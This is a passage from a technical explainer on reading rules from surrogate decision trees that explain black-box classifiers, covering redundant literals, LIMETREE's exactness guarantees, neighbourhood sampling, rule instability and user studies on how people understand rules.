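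In the discussion example, the path "short AND follow-up AND known author" predicts "reads". The literal "short" is needed because a long item could reach a leaf for "skips". "Follow-up" can be removed because a short item that starts a new thread also gets "reads". "Known author" is needed because a short follow-up by an unknown author would get "skips". The shortened rule is "IF short AND known author THEN reads".

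The result can depend on the order in which the literals are tested. Suppose that x₁ = 1 is enough for a guarantee, and so is the combination of x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 1. If a path contains all three literals and the analyst tests x₁ first, the procedure removes it and keeps the other two. If the analyst tests x₁ last, only x₁ remains. Neither rule can be shortened further, although the first has two literals and the second has one.

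The shortened rules for a class may also overlap. In the tree with three leaves, the full paths to leaves with values of at least 0.90 are "x₁ = 1" and "x₁ = 0 AND x₂ = 1", and no input can satisfy both. After shortening, the rules become "x₁ = 1" and "x₂ = 1", so an input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1 satisfies both.

### How common redundancy is

Izza and colleagues looked for redundant literals in trees built by different learning algorithms and in trees printed in textbooks, surveys and research papers. They found redundant literals almost everywhere, and these could make up a large share of a path. Removing them took negligible time.

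Redundancy occurred even in trees from algorithms that search for the best small tree. One such tree predicts whether player x has won a game of tic-tac-toe. One of its paths to a win has five literals: x does not hold the middle, the top left or the bottom left, but does hold the bottom right and the top right. At least two of the five are redundant. The full rule lists not holding the middle as a condition for winning, although the tree always predicts a win when x holds it. The tree would also predict a win if x held the bottom left and the other conditions were unchanged.

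Izza and colleagues also prove that redundancy has no upper limit, even in the smallest possible tree for a task. For example, suppose the class is positive if at least one of n features is present. Any tree for this task has to test all n features before predicting the negative class. The last test on that path also has a branch to a positive leaf. The path to the positive leaf has n literals, n − 1 for absent features and one for a present feature, but the present feature alone guarantees the class. With 20 features, 19 of the 20 literals are redundant. Trees without redundancy exist only for a very restricted group of functions, and Izza and colleagues consider such functions unlikely to occur in practice.

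These findings concern predicted classes and do not carry over directly to highest-probability rules, because many leaves can share a class but their stored probabilities usually differ. If the analyst shortens the rule for the highest-probability leaf so that it also covers a leaf with a lower probability, the rule no longer guarantees the highest probability, only a lower one.

The complete tree for the invented three-segment photograph shows how much lower it may be. Its highest-probability rule for Labrador is "coat visible AND face visible AND ball hidden", with a value of 0.96. The table gives the lowest leaf value that each version of the rule allows and the average over the leaves it covers, with equal weights:

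| Rule | Lowest value | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Coat visible, face visible, ball hidden | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Face visible, ball hidden | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Coat visible, ball hidden | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| Coat visible, face visible | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Ball hidden | 0.10 | 0.465 |

The coat literal is redundant if the analyst accepts a guarantee of at least 0.60, but all three literals are necessary if the required minimum is 0.90.

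### Allowing a share of exceptions

An exact guarantee can keep a literal in the rule because of a single rare exception. A probabilistic sufficient reason requires that the tree assign the class to at least a stated share, such as 95%, of the inputs that satisfy the rule. This share is the rule's precision measured against the tree. An anchor has a similar requirement, but its precision is measured against the black box and has to be estimated from queries. For a tree, the analyst can calculate precision exactly by adding up how often inputs that satisfy the rule reach each leaf of that class, if these frequencies are known. The calculation is simple if the features are independent or the analyst uses a fixed list of inputs.

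Finding a short rule is harder, because removing a literal can raise or lower the precision. Suppose a tree predicts the positive class if two features are both present or both absent. In 70% of inputs both are absent, and each of the other three combinations accounts for 10%. The rule "both present" has a precision of 100%. Removing one literal lowers the precision to 50%, but removing both leaves the empty rule, which has a precision of 80%. If the required precision is 75%, a procedure that tests one literal at a time keeps both, although the empty rule would be enough.

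The analyst may have to try every combination of the rule's literals to be sure that no smaller set meets the requirement. This is easy for a path with 10 literals, which has 1,024 subsets, but a path with 40 has about 1.1 trillion. No algorithm can find the smallest set in polynomial time for every decision tree unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. The difficulty is mostly theoretical for shallow surrogate trees, but for deep ones the analyst may have to accept a rule that is longer than necessary.

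### Paths as linear constraints

REASONX, the tool by State and colleagues for reasoning over decision trees, stores each path as a set of linear constraints. A linear constraint compares a weighted sum of features with a number:

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b

The comparison can also be <, =, > or ≥. The simplest case is a threshold on one feature, such as "age above 40". For a categorical feature, REASONX creates a 0/1 variable for each category and requires these variables to add up to 1. "Job is not clerk" then becomes "clerk = 0". AND joins the constraints on one path, and OR joins the paths.

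This format lets a user ask about inputs that are only partly known. In one example, a tree classifies the water in a cup as liquid if the sum of the room temperature and the warming from a heater is between 0 and 100 °C. If the user specifies only a room temperature of −10 °C, REASONX can calculate that the water is liquid when the heater adds more than 10 and less than 110 degrees.

REASONX answers a query by combining a few basic operations. Suppose a tree predicts class 0 if x₁ + x₂ is below 5 and class 1 otherwise, and a user with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2 wants to know how to get class 1 without changing x₁. REASONX selects the paths that lead to class 1 with at least the required confidence, such as 0.95. It then adds the constraint x₁ = 2 to each path and discards the paths that contradict it. The answer is x₁ = 2 and x₂ ≥ 3. If the user also asks for the smallest change, the answer becomes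 x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. Because the answer is itself a set of constraints, the user can add conditions to it and query again.

Confidence in these queries is the share of cases with the predicted class. An analyst who wants paths with a high average probability from the black box would have to store that average at each leaf instead.

REASONX can also project an answer onto selected features, but this does not produce a sufficient reason. Suppose class 1 requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 5 and x₂ can be anything from 0 to 4. Projecting the rule onto x₁ gives x₁ ≥ 1, because for each such value some x₂ makes the sum large enough. With x₁ = 1, however, only x₂ = 4 does so. Class 1 is guaranteed for every x₂ only when x₁ ≥ 5, so someone who reads the projected rule as a guarantee would be wrong for many inputs.

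### A proof about the tree

These guarantees are proved only for the surrogate tree. In the tree with three leaves, "x₂ = 1 guarantees at least 0.90" is a statement about leaf values, which are averages. Suppose the leaf with 0.95 contains four versions of a picture, and the black box gives three of them 1.00 and the fourth 0.80. If the fourth has x₂ = 1, the shortened rule is true of the tree but false of the black box. The original path required x₁ = 0, so it did not cover this version. Shortening a rule can therefore add errors even if the logic is correct. Checking the shortened rule against the black box requires new queries unless the tree already reproduces every output.

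State and colleagues make the same point about adding conditions. If a surrogate's rule does not match the black box perfectly, its fidelity may change substantially in a smaller region, so they estimate it again there. By default, REASONX samples 10,000 points uniformly from the region and checks how many the black box puts in the predicted class. This works only if the rule fixes all the categorical and ordinal features and limits the range of the continuous ones. Uniform sampling ignores correlations between features, so the result may differ from the fidelity on real data.

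Proving sufficiency directly for the black box is usually impractical. Testing whether a set of conditions is sufficient over all possible inputs is co-NP-complete for classifiers in general (Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui, 2024, *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*), so no known method is fast in every case. Testing sufficiency on a sample takes only one comparison per input.

However, reasons that hold on a sample can contradict each other. Suppose a sample consists of a young applicant with a high income, whose loan the black box approves, and an older applicant with a low income, whose loan it denies. On this sample, "young" is sufficient for approval and "low income" for denial, but a young applicant with a low income satisfies both. Amgoud and colleagues prove that no method can always find a reason in the sample, keep it free of removable conditions and avoid such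 contradictions. Reasons proved for all inputs of a surrogate tree cannot conflict, because the tree gives each input only one class, but they can still be wrong about the black box.

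## Whether the rule is true of the black box

A path rule is a claim that the black box gives a class a certain probability when certain conditions hold. The whole tree's fidelity score is a poor test of that claim because it averages over all the leaves, while the rule describes only one.

### An accurate tree with an inaccurate rule

In the three-segment example with the coat, the face and the ball, the four-leaf tree reproduces 91% of the variance in the black box's probabilities for Labrador. Its highest-probability rule is "IF face visible AND ball hidden THEN Labrador 0.78". Two versions of the picture satisfy this rule. The black box gives 0.96 to the one with the coat visible and 0.60 to the one with it hidden, so the rule is wrong by 0.18 for each. The root-mean-square error over all eight versions is only 0.09, because the other three leaves are accurate to within 0.05.

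A poor tree can also contain a good rule. With a single split on the ball, the tree reproduces only 42% of the variance, but its rule "IF ball visible THEN Labrador 0.05" is within 0.03 of the black box for all four versions it covers. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) make a similar point about TRUSTEE, their tool for extracting trees from network traffic classifiers. One branch may cover most samples of a class and expose a flaw in the black box, even if the whole tree matches it badly.

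The dog photograph in *LIMETREE* provides a more extreme case. A tree of depth two splits first on segment 8 (the ball) and then, where the ball is hidden, on segment 3 (the dog's face). In the leaf for a hidden ball and a visible face, golden retriever is only slightly ahead of Labrador retriever. This leaf covers 64 of the 256 versions of the picture, including three that appear elsewhere in the article:

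- With only the ball hidden, the black box gives golden retriever 97%.
- With segments 1, 2 and 7 hidden as well, it gives Labrador retriever 98%.
- With only segments 1 and 8 hidden, it still predicts a tennis ball.

For two of these pictures, the black box puts almost all its confidence in one breed. The leaf shows a near-tie because it averages opposite answers, so someone reading it would think that the black box can hardly distinguish the breeds once the ball is gone.

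### Figures to report with a rule

An analyst can prevent this misreading by reporting more than the average. For the invented photograph, the full statement might be:

When the face is visible and the ball is hidden, the rule predicts Labrador with an average confidence of 0.78, within a range of 0.60 to 0.96. The rule covers 2 of the 8 versions and has a precision of 100%, with 2 versions queried.

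The range shows how far the black box departs from the average. Precision, which State and colleagues call the fidelity of a leaf, can be perfect even when the range is wide, as it is here. They have to assume high surrogate fidelity before treating reasoning about the tree as reasoning about the black box. Coverage measures how general the rule is, and the number of queries shows how much evidence supports the other figures. TRUSTEE prints the number of samples on each branch for this reason.

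If the analyst has queried only some of the inputs that satisfy the rule, the true range may be wider than the observed one. For n independent new samples, the probability that the next output falls outside the observed range is at most

2 / (n + 1)

This is 18% after 10 samples and 2% after 100. The samples must be new because those used to fit the tree also helped select the rule, which biases the rule's average upward.

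### LIMETREE's two guarantees

*LIMETREE* offers two ways to make a tree exact. The first corrects the value in each leaf so that it matches the black box for one chosen input. For a leaf t, that input is the minimal point, the version that reaches the leaf with the fewest features removed:

x_min(t) = arg max Σ xᵢ, over all x in {0, 1}ᵈ that reach leaf t

The original input is all ones, so the largest sum means the smallest change. Finding the minimal point takes no search. The path fixes some features, and the analyst sets all the others to 1. This also means that each leaf has exactly one minimal point. The analyst then builds the corresponding picture, queries the black box and overwrites the leaf's values with its output:

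g꜀(t) = f꜀(IR⁻¹(x_min(t))), for every class c being explained

According to Lemma 1 in the article, the corrected tree agrees with the black box at every minimal point. The proof requires a deterministic representation, in which converting a vector to a picture and back returns the same vector. The picture built from a leaf's minimal point then belongs only to that leaf. The black box must also be deterministic, so that it gives this picture the same probabilities every time. Since the corrected leaf stores those probabilities, the tree and the black box agree. The correction works only for leaves. The root and every other node on the path where all features are visible have the intact photograph as their minimal point, so they would all store the same values.

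The second guarantee, Corollary 1, covers complete trees, in which every combination of features has its own leaf. Each combination is then the minimal point of its leaf, so the agreement in Lemma 1 extends to all 2ᵈ combinations. If the analyst has queried every combination, no correction is needed, because each leaf's average comes from a single output.

Applying the correction to the four-leaf Labrador tree gives these values:

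| Leaf | Average | Corrected value | Black box with the coat also hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face visible, ball hidden | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Face hidden, ball hidden | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Face visible, ball visible | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Face hidden, ball visible | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The highest-probability rule now gives 0.96, which is correct when only the ball is hidden. When the coat is hidden too, the rule is wrong by 0.36, twice as much as before. The tree's total squared error also doubles, from 0.070 to 0.140, and the share of variance it reproduces falls from 91% to 83%.

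This correction cannot improve the fit, because the average is already the value with the smallest squared error. Replacing the average v̄ of n equally weighted outputs with another value v adds n(v − v̄)² to the error. Sokol and Flach found the same effect in their experiments, where corrected trees had to be deeper to match the fidelity of uncorrected ones. In their dog photograph, the correction would turn the near-tie between the breeds into 97% for golden retriever. The rule would then give the correct confidence for the picture with only the ball hidden, but its confidence would be at least 95 percentage points too high for the picture that the black box classifies as a Labrador.

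A corrected rule is therefore exact only if it means "hide the ball and leave everything else as it is". *LIMETREE* is inconsistent on this point. It first includes path rules among the explanations that Lemma 1 makes fully faithful, but later limits the guarantee to counterfactuals and to examples taken from the minimal points. The narrower claim is correct for a rule that covers several inputs.

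Neither guarantee covers tables with columns cut into ranges, because one vector of ones and zeros can stand for many different rows, or a black box that adds random noise to its outputs. Even for an ordinary photograph and a deterministic classifier, the guarantees cover only the combinations of visible and hidden segments. A complete tree with eight segments is exact for 256 pictures, but it gives no information about a photograph of the same dog taken a second later, a picture with the ball half covered, or the same segments covered in grey instead of black.

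### Choosing the neighbourhood

When the analyst can't query every combination, the result depends on which inputs the surrogate learns from and how much weight each receives. For tables, LIME draws samples from the whole range of the data and gives more weight to those near the input being explained. Distant samples can still dominate the fit because there are so many of them, as Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) show in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity*. They trained a random forest on 1,000 points forming two interlocking half-moons and used LIME to explain three predictions in different places. LIME's lines between the classes all had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary clearly ran in different directions near each point.

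To measure the problem, they calculated fidelity only for inputs close to the one being explained:

LocalFid(x, s) = Acc(b(z), s(z)), for inputs z drawn uniformly from a ball around x

where b is the black box, s is the surrogate and Acc is a measure of agreement such as AUC, for which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. For the half-moons, LIME's fidelity was worse in small balls than in large ones. A local surrogate should show the opposite pattern.

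Laugel and colleagues then changed the sampling. Their method searches outward from the input until it finds the nearest point that the black box puts in the other class, and draws all its samples around that point. They compared it with standard LIME and with a version of LIME whose weighting they had tuned for each data set:

| Data set | LIME | LIME with tuned weights | Samples around the boundary |
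|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the weights solved most of the problem for the half-moons, but it helped little on the real data sets and slightly reduced fidelity on tennis. The size of the ball is unclear because the text gives a radius of 20% of the largest distance from the input, while the table's caption gives 5%.

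These surrogates were linear, so the numbers don't carry over to trees, but trees have a related weakness. Laugel and colleagues note that features near the root of a tree influence predictions over a wide area, while features that matter only locally appear near the leaves. If the samples come from too wide an area, a shallow tree may use all its splits on widely important features and never reach the local ones. Sampling around the boundary doesn't solve this for a highest-probability rule, because the black box is usually unsure there. The surrogate's fidelity matters for such a rule only among inputs that satisfy its conditions, wherever they are.

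A neighbourhood can also be too small. In the three-segment example, reducing the width of the weighting function from 0.25 to 0.05 cuts the weight of a version with one hidden segment from 0.76 to about 0.001, and the weights of versions with more hidden segments almost to zero. After one split, the tree gives the rule "IF ball hidden THEN Labrador 0.96". The weighted loss is about 0.000002, so the algorithm stops. But the black box's outputs for the four versions without the ball are 0.96, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. The last three have almost no weight, so they barely affect the tree or the loss. An analyst who calculates fidelity with the same weights would find the tree nearly perfect.

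*s-LIME* reports a similar problem with linear surrogates, which may degenerate as the width approaches zero. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) proposes that users explore a range of neighbourhood sizes instead of looking for a single correct one, and prefer surrogates that remain accurate over a larger neighbourhood. For the invented photograph, the rule with the face visible and the ball hidden gives 0.78 with equal weights and 0.87 with a width of 0.25. At a width of 0.05, the condition about the face disappears. Comparing these results would show the analyst that the rule depends on the weighting.

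### Different samples, different rules

Two analysts can use the same settings and still get different rules because they drew different samples. Suppose each of them queries only four of the eight versions of the invented photograph:

| | First analyst | Second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Ball hidden | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Ball and coat hidden | 0.60 | – |
| Coat and face hidden | 0.02 | – |
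| Ball and face hidden | – | 0.20 |
| Everything hidden | – | 0.10 |

For the first analyst, the best split is on the ball, followed by the coat. For the second, it is on the face, followed by the ball. Both trees reproduce their own four queries exactly, but their highest-probability rules differ:

- IF ball hidden AND coat visible THEN Labrador 0.96
- IF face visible AND ball hidden THEN Labrador 0.96

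Each rule also covers one version of the picture that its author never queried. The first rule covers the version with the ball and the face hidden, to which the black box gives only 0.20. The second covers the version with the ball and the coat hidden, which gets 0.60. Both rules are wrong about these versions, but they can still fit the sample perfectly because the sample doesn't include them.

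Bouyahia and Kalogeratos still list this instability among LIME's main weaknesses in 2026. Jacobs and colleagues try to reduce it in TRUSTEE by fitting many trees. Their algorithm takes a random part of the data, fits a tree to the black box's predictions and finds the cases where the tree predicts something different. It adds those cases to the data, with the black box's answers, and repeats the process. After several rounds, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity and prunes it to the k branches that cover the most samples. It runs this procedure several times and returns the tree whose predictions most often match those of the others.

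Choosing the most typical tree makes an unusual explanation less likely, but Jacobs and colleagues warn that a second run will usually start from a different tree. Agreement between trees is also weaker evidence than agreement with the black box, because if every sample misses the same kind of input, all the trees may be wrong about it in the same way. Two trees can also make identical predictions while testing different features, so a perfect agreement score doesn't show that their rules are the same.

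The analyst can query all eight versions of an input with three segments, but an input with 40 segments has too many versions to query. In that case, the analyst can instead refit the tree with several random seeds, note which literals keep appearing, and test the chosen rule with new queries. In the example, one new query for each rule would be enough to find the error.

### Inputs unlike anything real

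A rule can be exactly true of the black box and still concern inputs that never occur in use. In *LIMETREE*, the black box does output 98% for Labrador, but for a photograph with four of its eight segments blacked out. Classifiers learn from ordinary photographs, not partly blacked-out ones, so a high probability for a blacked-out photograph may have little to do with the features the black box uses to classify an intact one.

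If the black box's outputs for strange inputs are erratic, some will be very high by accident, and a search for the highest probability will select those. Unlike sampling error, this problem can't be reduced by repeating the query, because the black box gives the same strange input the same high probability every time.

If the analyst generates tabular data by drawing each column separately, the samples may include impossible records, such as a 20-year-old who has held the same job for 25 years. Suppose the black box gives such applicants a 0.99 probability of approval because it has learned to favor long employment and not to penalize youth. The surrogate tree's best leaf may then require an age below 25 and more than 20 years of employment. This rule could describe the black box with perfect accuracy even though no real applicant satisfies it. Counting the real records that satisfy the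 rule would reveal the problem, so the analyst should calculate coverage on real data as well as on the generated samples.

Ordinary photographs contain no black patches, so such a count would always give zero for a rule about hidden segments. The analyst can instead repeat the queries with another cover, such as a blurred patch, a different colour or a retouched background. If the black box gives Labrador 98% with black patches and 30% with grey ones, the rule describes a reaction to black patches. If the probability stays high with several covers, it is more likely to reflect the visible parts of the dog, although all the covers could still skew the probability in the same direction.

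### Rudin's objection

*Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) states the usual justification for surrogates, that a surrogate highly similar to the black box can be interpreted in its place. Rudin rejected this approach for important decisions in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019). As *LIMETREE* and Jacobs and colleagues present the objection, explanations added after training can be unreliable and misleading because they may not reflect what the black box does. Rudin recommends starting with a model that people can read, such as a small decision tree, and disputes the common belief that this reduces accuracy.

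The invented example supports the first part of the objection. A tree that reproduces 91% of the variance would count as highly similar to the black box, yet the rule most likely to interest the reader is wrong by 0.18. If the black box were that small tree, its output would be 0.78 for both pictures, and the rule could not be wrong.

Sokol and Flach reply that a surrogate can be perfect. With a complete tree and a deterministic representation, every rule gives exactly the black box's output, and the method works for classifiers already in use. Their reply holds for a photograph with a few segments, but the rules don't generalise, since each covers a single version of the photograph that the analyst has already queried. The reply does not hold at all for tables cut into ranges. The complete tree also can't replace the black box, as Rudin would prefer a readable model to do, because it can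 classify only altered copies of one photograph.

Even a surrogate tree with perfect fidelity cannot fully show how the black box uses information. *LIMETREE* cites Rudin for the requirement that a good explanation should convey how a model uses information, as well as what information it uses. A complete tree records that showing the face raises the probability of Labrador from 0.20 to 0.96 when the ball is hidden and the coat is visible. It cannot show whether the black box responds to the shape of the ears, the colour of the nose or the texture of the fur, because all of these are in the same segment.

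Jacobs and colleagues answer Rudin differently. They consider readable models generally impractical for network security, where experts rely on trained black boxes to find complicated patterns in traffic. They use surrogate trees to look for defects, such as reliance on one accidental feature of the training data. One confirmed defect shows that the black box can't be trusted, but finding none doesn't show that it can be. An imperfect tree is adequate for this as long as someone checks each suspected defect against the data and the black box. A path rule is likewise safer as a suggestion about which queries to make next than as a final account of the black box.

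In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) require that a surrogate match the black box on every recorded input and be revised whenever a new observation contradicts it. They draw on constructive empiricism, a philosophy of science in which a theory must agree with everything observed but need not describe hidden causes correctly.

CoBoT is an algorithm demonstrated on a neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of shellfish, into three classes from seven measurements. It covers the observations with boxes, each of which has one class. If a new observation falls outside every box, CoBoT tries to stretch a box of the right class to include it. If it can't, it creates a new box. If the observation lands in a box of the wrong class, CoBoT dissolves that box and distributes its contents among other boxes. Each box initially uses at most three features, chosen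 by their LIME scores. If two observations have identical values for the chosen features but different classes, CoBoT allows one more feature and starts again.

The surrogate matches the black box on every recorded case, but Müller and colleagues don't guarantee that it will match on the next one. They also point out that several surrogates can match the black box perfectly on the same observations while using different logic. Suppose that every applicant on record with a high income also owns a home, and no one else does. "IF high income THEN approve" and "IF homeowner THEN approve" then fit the record equally well, whichever feature the black box uses. To narrow the choice, the surrogate must fit additional measurements, which are LIME scores in their demonstration. Those scores come from 5,000 random samples per input, so they may reintroduce some of LIME's instability. CoBoT also predicts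 only classes, but an analyst could apply the same principle to probabilities by widening a rule's reported range, or splitting the rule, whenever a new output falls outside that range.

### Rules that never contradict each other

Users may reasonably expect the explanations of two predictions not to contradict each other. Amgoud and colleagues examine how to guarantee this. They consider a surrogate that gives the same class as the black box for every input in a sample, and look for reasons that are sufficient for the surrogate over all possible inputs. A decision tree that matches the black box on the sample always exists, because a tree with at most m − 1 splits can put each of m different inputs in its own leaf, which the analyst labels with the black box's class for that input.

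Explanations read from the surrogate tree's paths provably combine two desirable properties: every input in the sample has an explanation, and explanations for different classes never conflict, because the surrogate gives each input only one class.

Amgoud and colleagues use an example data set of 101 zoo animals with 16 features and seven classes, and assume that the black box classifies all of them correctly. If the analyst looks for the shortest reasons that hold within the sample, "gives milk" is enough to make an antelope a mammal, and "has feathers" is enough to make a crow a bird. These reasons conflict for an imaginary animal that has feathers and gives milk. They then fitted a decision tree that matches all 101 animals and tests for milk first. The antelope's reason is still "gives milk", but the crow's becomes "gives no milk AND has feathers", so the two no longer conflict. Another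 method avoids conflicts without a surrogate, but it needed 14 of the 16 features to explain the antelope.

One drawback is that the reason for the crow is longer than it needs to be. Every animal with feathers in the sample is a bird, so "gives no milk" is unnecessary. The other drawback is that consistency is a property of the surrogate, and the choice of surrogate is partly arbitrary. A tree could equally well test for feathers first. It would match the same 101 animals and give "has feathers" for the crow and "has no feathers AND gives milk" for the antelope. These explanations don't conflict with each other either. However, the first tree classifies the feathered animal that gives milk as a mammal, and the second classifies it as a bird. At most one of them agrees with the black box, and we can't tell which from the sample.

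The theorem is about classes, and it requires the surrogate to match the black box on the whole sample. A tree that stores average probabilities usually doesn't, but it may match on a yes-or-no question about the probability. In the invented photograph, the four-leaf tree correctly identifies all the versions in which Labrador gets at least 0.5. "Face visible AND ball hidden" is therefore a sufficient reason for that conclusion, and it is true of the black box for all eight versions because the sample includes every combination of segments. If the threshold is 0.7, the tree places both versions in the 0.78 leaf above the threshold, although the black box gives one of them only 0.60. The tree's explanations would still be consistent with each other, but this one would be false of the black box.

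## What people understand from a rule

A reader can misunderstand a path rule even when it is true of the black box, for example by assuming that all its conditions matter equally. Studies have measured how quickly people answer questions about a model, how well they predict its output, how easy or appealing they find an explanation, and whether they trust the model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Researchers often call this last measure warranted trust. Each measure needs a separate test because an explanation that people like may not help them predict the model's output.

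### LIMETREE's pilot study

*LIMETREE* reports a pilot study with eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning. Each saw a photograph divided into three segments with one object in each, such as a cat, a dog and a ball. LIME needed a separate explanation for each of the six classes, two per object, while one tree covered all six. The participants saw both methods in random order, after a short tutorial on reading the tree.

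For each method, participants answered six questions about how one object affects the black box's confidence in another, such as whether the presence of a cat raises, lowers or does not affect its confidence that there is a dog. They had already answered similar questions by intuition, and those answers had little in common with the later ones, which suggests that they used the explanations.

Eight participants answered 25% more of the questions correctly with the tree than with LIME. However, all eight rated LIME easy or very easy to use, and rated extracting explanations from the tree difficult or very difficult. Sokol and Flach suspect that the participants misread LIME's explanations and were overconfident.

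The accuracy result is weak evidence because eight people answering six questions give only 48 answers per method, and the article includes no raw scores or significance test. If 24 answers were correct with LIME, 25% more would be 30, a gain of less than one question per person. If the figure means 25 percentage points, the gain is 12 answers, and a few participants could account for most of it. The ratings are more convincing because, if each person had been equally likely to find either method harder, the chance of all eight agreeing would be 1 in 128.

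The pilot tested how well people read a whole tree, not a rule already extracted from it. Sokol and Flach point out that a program can extract the rule, so people who receive only the rule may avoid the difficulty of reading the tree. They may also lose the benefit, because they can't tell from "IF face visible AND ball hidden THEN Labrador 0.78" whether hiding the ball raised or lowered the probability. To find out, they would have to compare the rule with another leaf, which the pilot's participants could do because they had the whole tree.

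### Trees, lists and tables

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, compared a surrogate tree with a rule list, a sequence of "if … else if …" lines in which the first matching line decides the outcome. Both explained a random forest that predicts the risk of diabetes. The tree had 31 nodes and the list had nine lines. Forty-six graduate students with a background in machine learning answered five questions about each.

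Participants were more accurate with the tree than with the list, although the tree was much larger, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.02). The structure of the list caused particular difficulty, for example on a question about patients who take a certain arthritis medication. The third line of the list determines the outcome for these patients, so the later lines don't apply to them. Only 65% of participants answered this question correctly, compared with 91% for a similar question about the tree. *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics*, a longer account of the same study by Bastani, Bastani and Kim, reports that many participants kept applying lines further down the list.

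A line in a rule list is short because it leaves out the condition that no earlier line matched. A path rule states all its conditions, so it can be read alone. The result therefore gives some support to writing conditions out even when this makes a rule longer, but the support is indirect because the participants read a tree and the two explanations also differed in content. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small, specialised group and one data set. In a second test, on a program that balances a pole on a moving cart, the students did about equally well with a 15-node tree and with a set of separate rules.

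The researchers also checked whether reading each explanation correctly would give the right answer about the black box. On four diabetes questions, the tree's answers matched the random forest's all four times and the list's matched three times, so someone who understood the list perfectly would still have been wrong about the black box on one question.

Other experiments have compared layouts. Yuan, Barr and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets*, summarise several of them:

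- Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared tables, trees and lists, and people did best with tables.
- Subramanian and colleagues (1992) found trees better than tables for following conditional logic.
- Vessey and Weber (1986) found structured if-then text better than trees or tables for identifying the conditions that lead to a given action.
- Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021) found that lining up conditions on the same feature made people much faster but hardly more accurate.

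The best layout seems to depend on the task. A highest-probability rule starts from a class and gives the conditions for it. This most resembles the task in Vessey and Weber's experiment, so plain text may suit it well.

Yuan and colleagues also tested their own layout, a tree in which all conditions on the same feature appear in one column. Twenty-four student volunteers with some experience of machine learning practised on diabetes data, then each answered ten questions about a classifier that predicts loan defaults, such as which rule a node represents or which node combines two given conditions. Of their 240 answers, 233 were correct. Almost all the students agreed that the tasks were easy, but while 21 agreed strongly for tasks that involved reading a single node, only nine did for tasks that involved searching.

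These scores show that the diagram is legible, but not that it is better than a plain list, because the volunteers used no other layout. The questions also covered only information on the screen, not what the classifier would do if an applicant's details changed. The same limits apply to an earlier test in *Surrogate Decision Tree Visualization* (Di Castro and Bertini, 2019), in which five people experienced in machine learning correctly read rules from a table displayed next to a surrogate tree.

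### Predicting the black box

*Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested whether explanations help people predict a model's output. The study used two neural networks, each with six input features. One judged the quality of wine, and the other told edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Some of the 340 participants received a surrogate tree, some a linear surrogate with a weight for each feature, and some a mixture. Participants predicted the network's output in 40 trials, and in 40 more they changed one feature to try to reverse it. The explanation was visible in some trials and hidden in others.

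The clearest differences between trees and weights were:

| Task | Data | Tree | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output, explanation visible | Mushrooms | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict the output from memory | Wine | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the output | Wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

Guessing would give 50% on the prediction tasks. The researchers chose the trials so that the explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so a person who followed the tree exactly would have scored about 90%. Participants scored 78.7% with the tree in view, so they made a fair number of errors in reading it.

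Rules were also hard to remember. When the tree was hidden, accuracy fell to 63.9% on both data sets, whereas hiding the weights made no significant difference. In an earlier study, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud, and some recalled the wrong feature or threshold, including one who used 0.56 where the tree had 0.72. A path rule with several thresholds is likely to cause the same problem for anyone applying it from memory.

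The low score for reversing the output has a different cause. Participants with the tree tended to make small changes, probably to move a feature just past a threshold. Rawshan and colleagues simulated this strategy and found that it rarely worked for wine, because the network's output didn't change where the tree's did, so someone who understood the tree correctly could still fail.

The general public might do worse than these results suggest, because 300 other people failed a simple comprehension test and took no further part. Participants also worked with global trees and had to find the right path themselves, a step that someone given a finished path rule skips.

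Neither kind of explanation was consistently better. Rawshan and colleagues note that earlier studies also disagree. Anchors made some prediction tasks easier and more accurate, but in a broader comparison LIME's weights were more helpful than rules.

### How many conditions people use

In a second study, Yuan and colleagues watched seven practitioners from a bank use their software in sessions of 90 to 120 minutes, including training and a closing interview. In the main part, the practitioners explored the loan classifier while thinking aloud and preparing to summarise how it behaved. The software displayed rules of various lengths, but the practitioners almost never reasoned about more than two conditions at once, and most often looked at the effect of a single feature. Several also wanted to move a threshold and see what happened, which the software didn't allow.

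This shows only what seven people chose to do, which may differ from what they were able to do. Yuan and colleagues say it is unknown whether two or three conditions is a basic limit of human reasoning. If it is, few people could reason about all eight conditions in *LIMETREE*'s rule for Labrador retriever at once.

Experiments on rule length have had mixed results. Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between trees of depth two and depth three, but one extra condition is a small change. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver and colleagues (2016) asked 69 people questions about trees of different shapes. How deep in the tree people had to look to find the answer mattered most, more than the number of leaves. This favours showing a reader one path instead of the whole tree, but also suggests that a long path is still hard to use.

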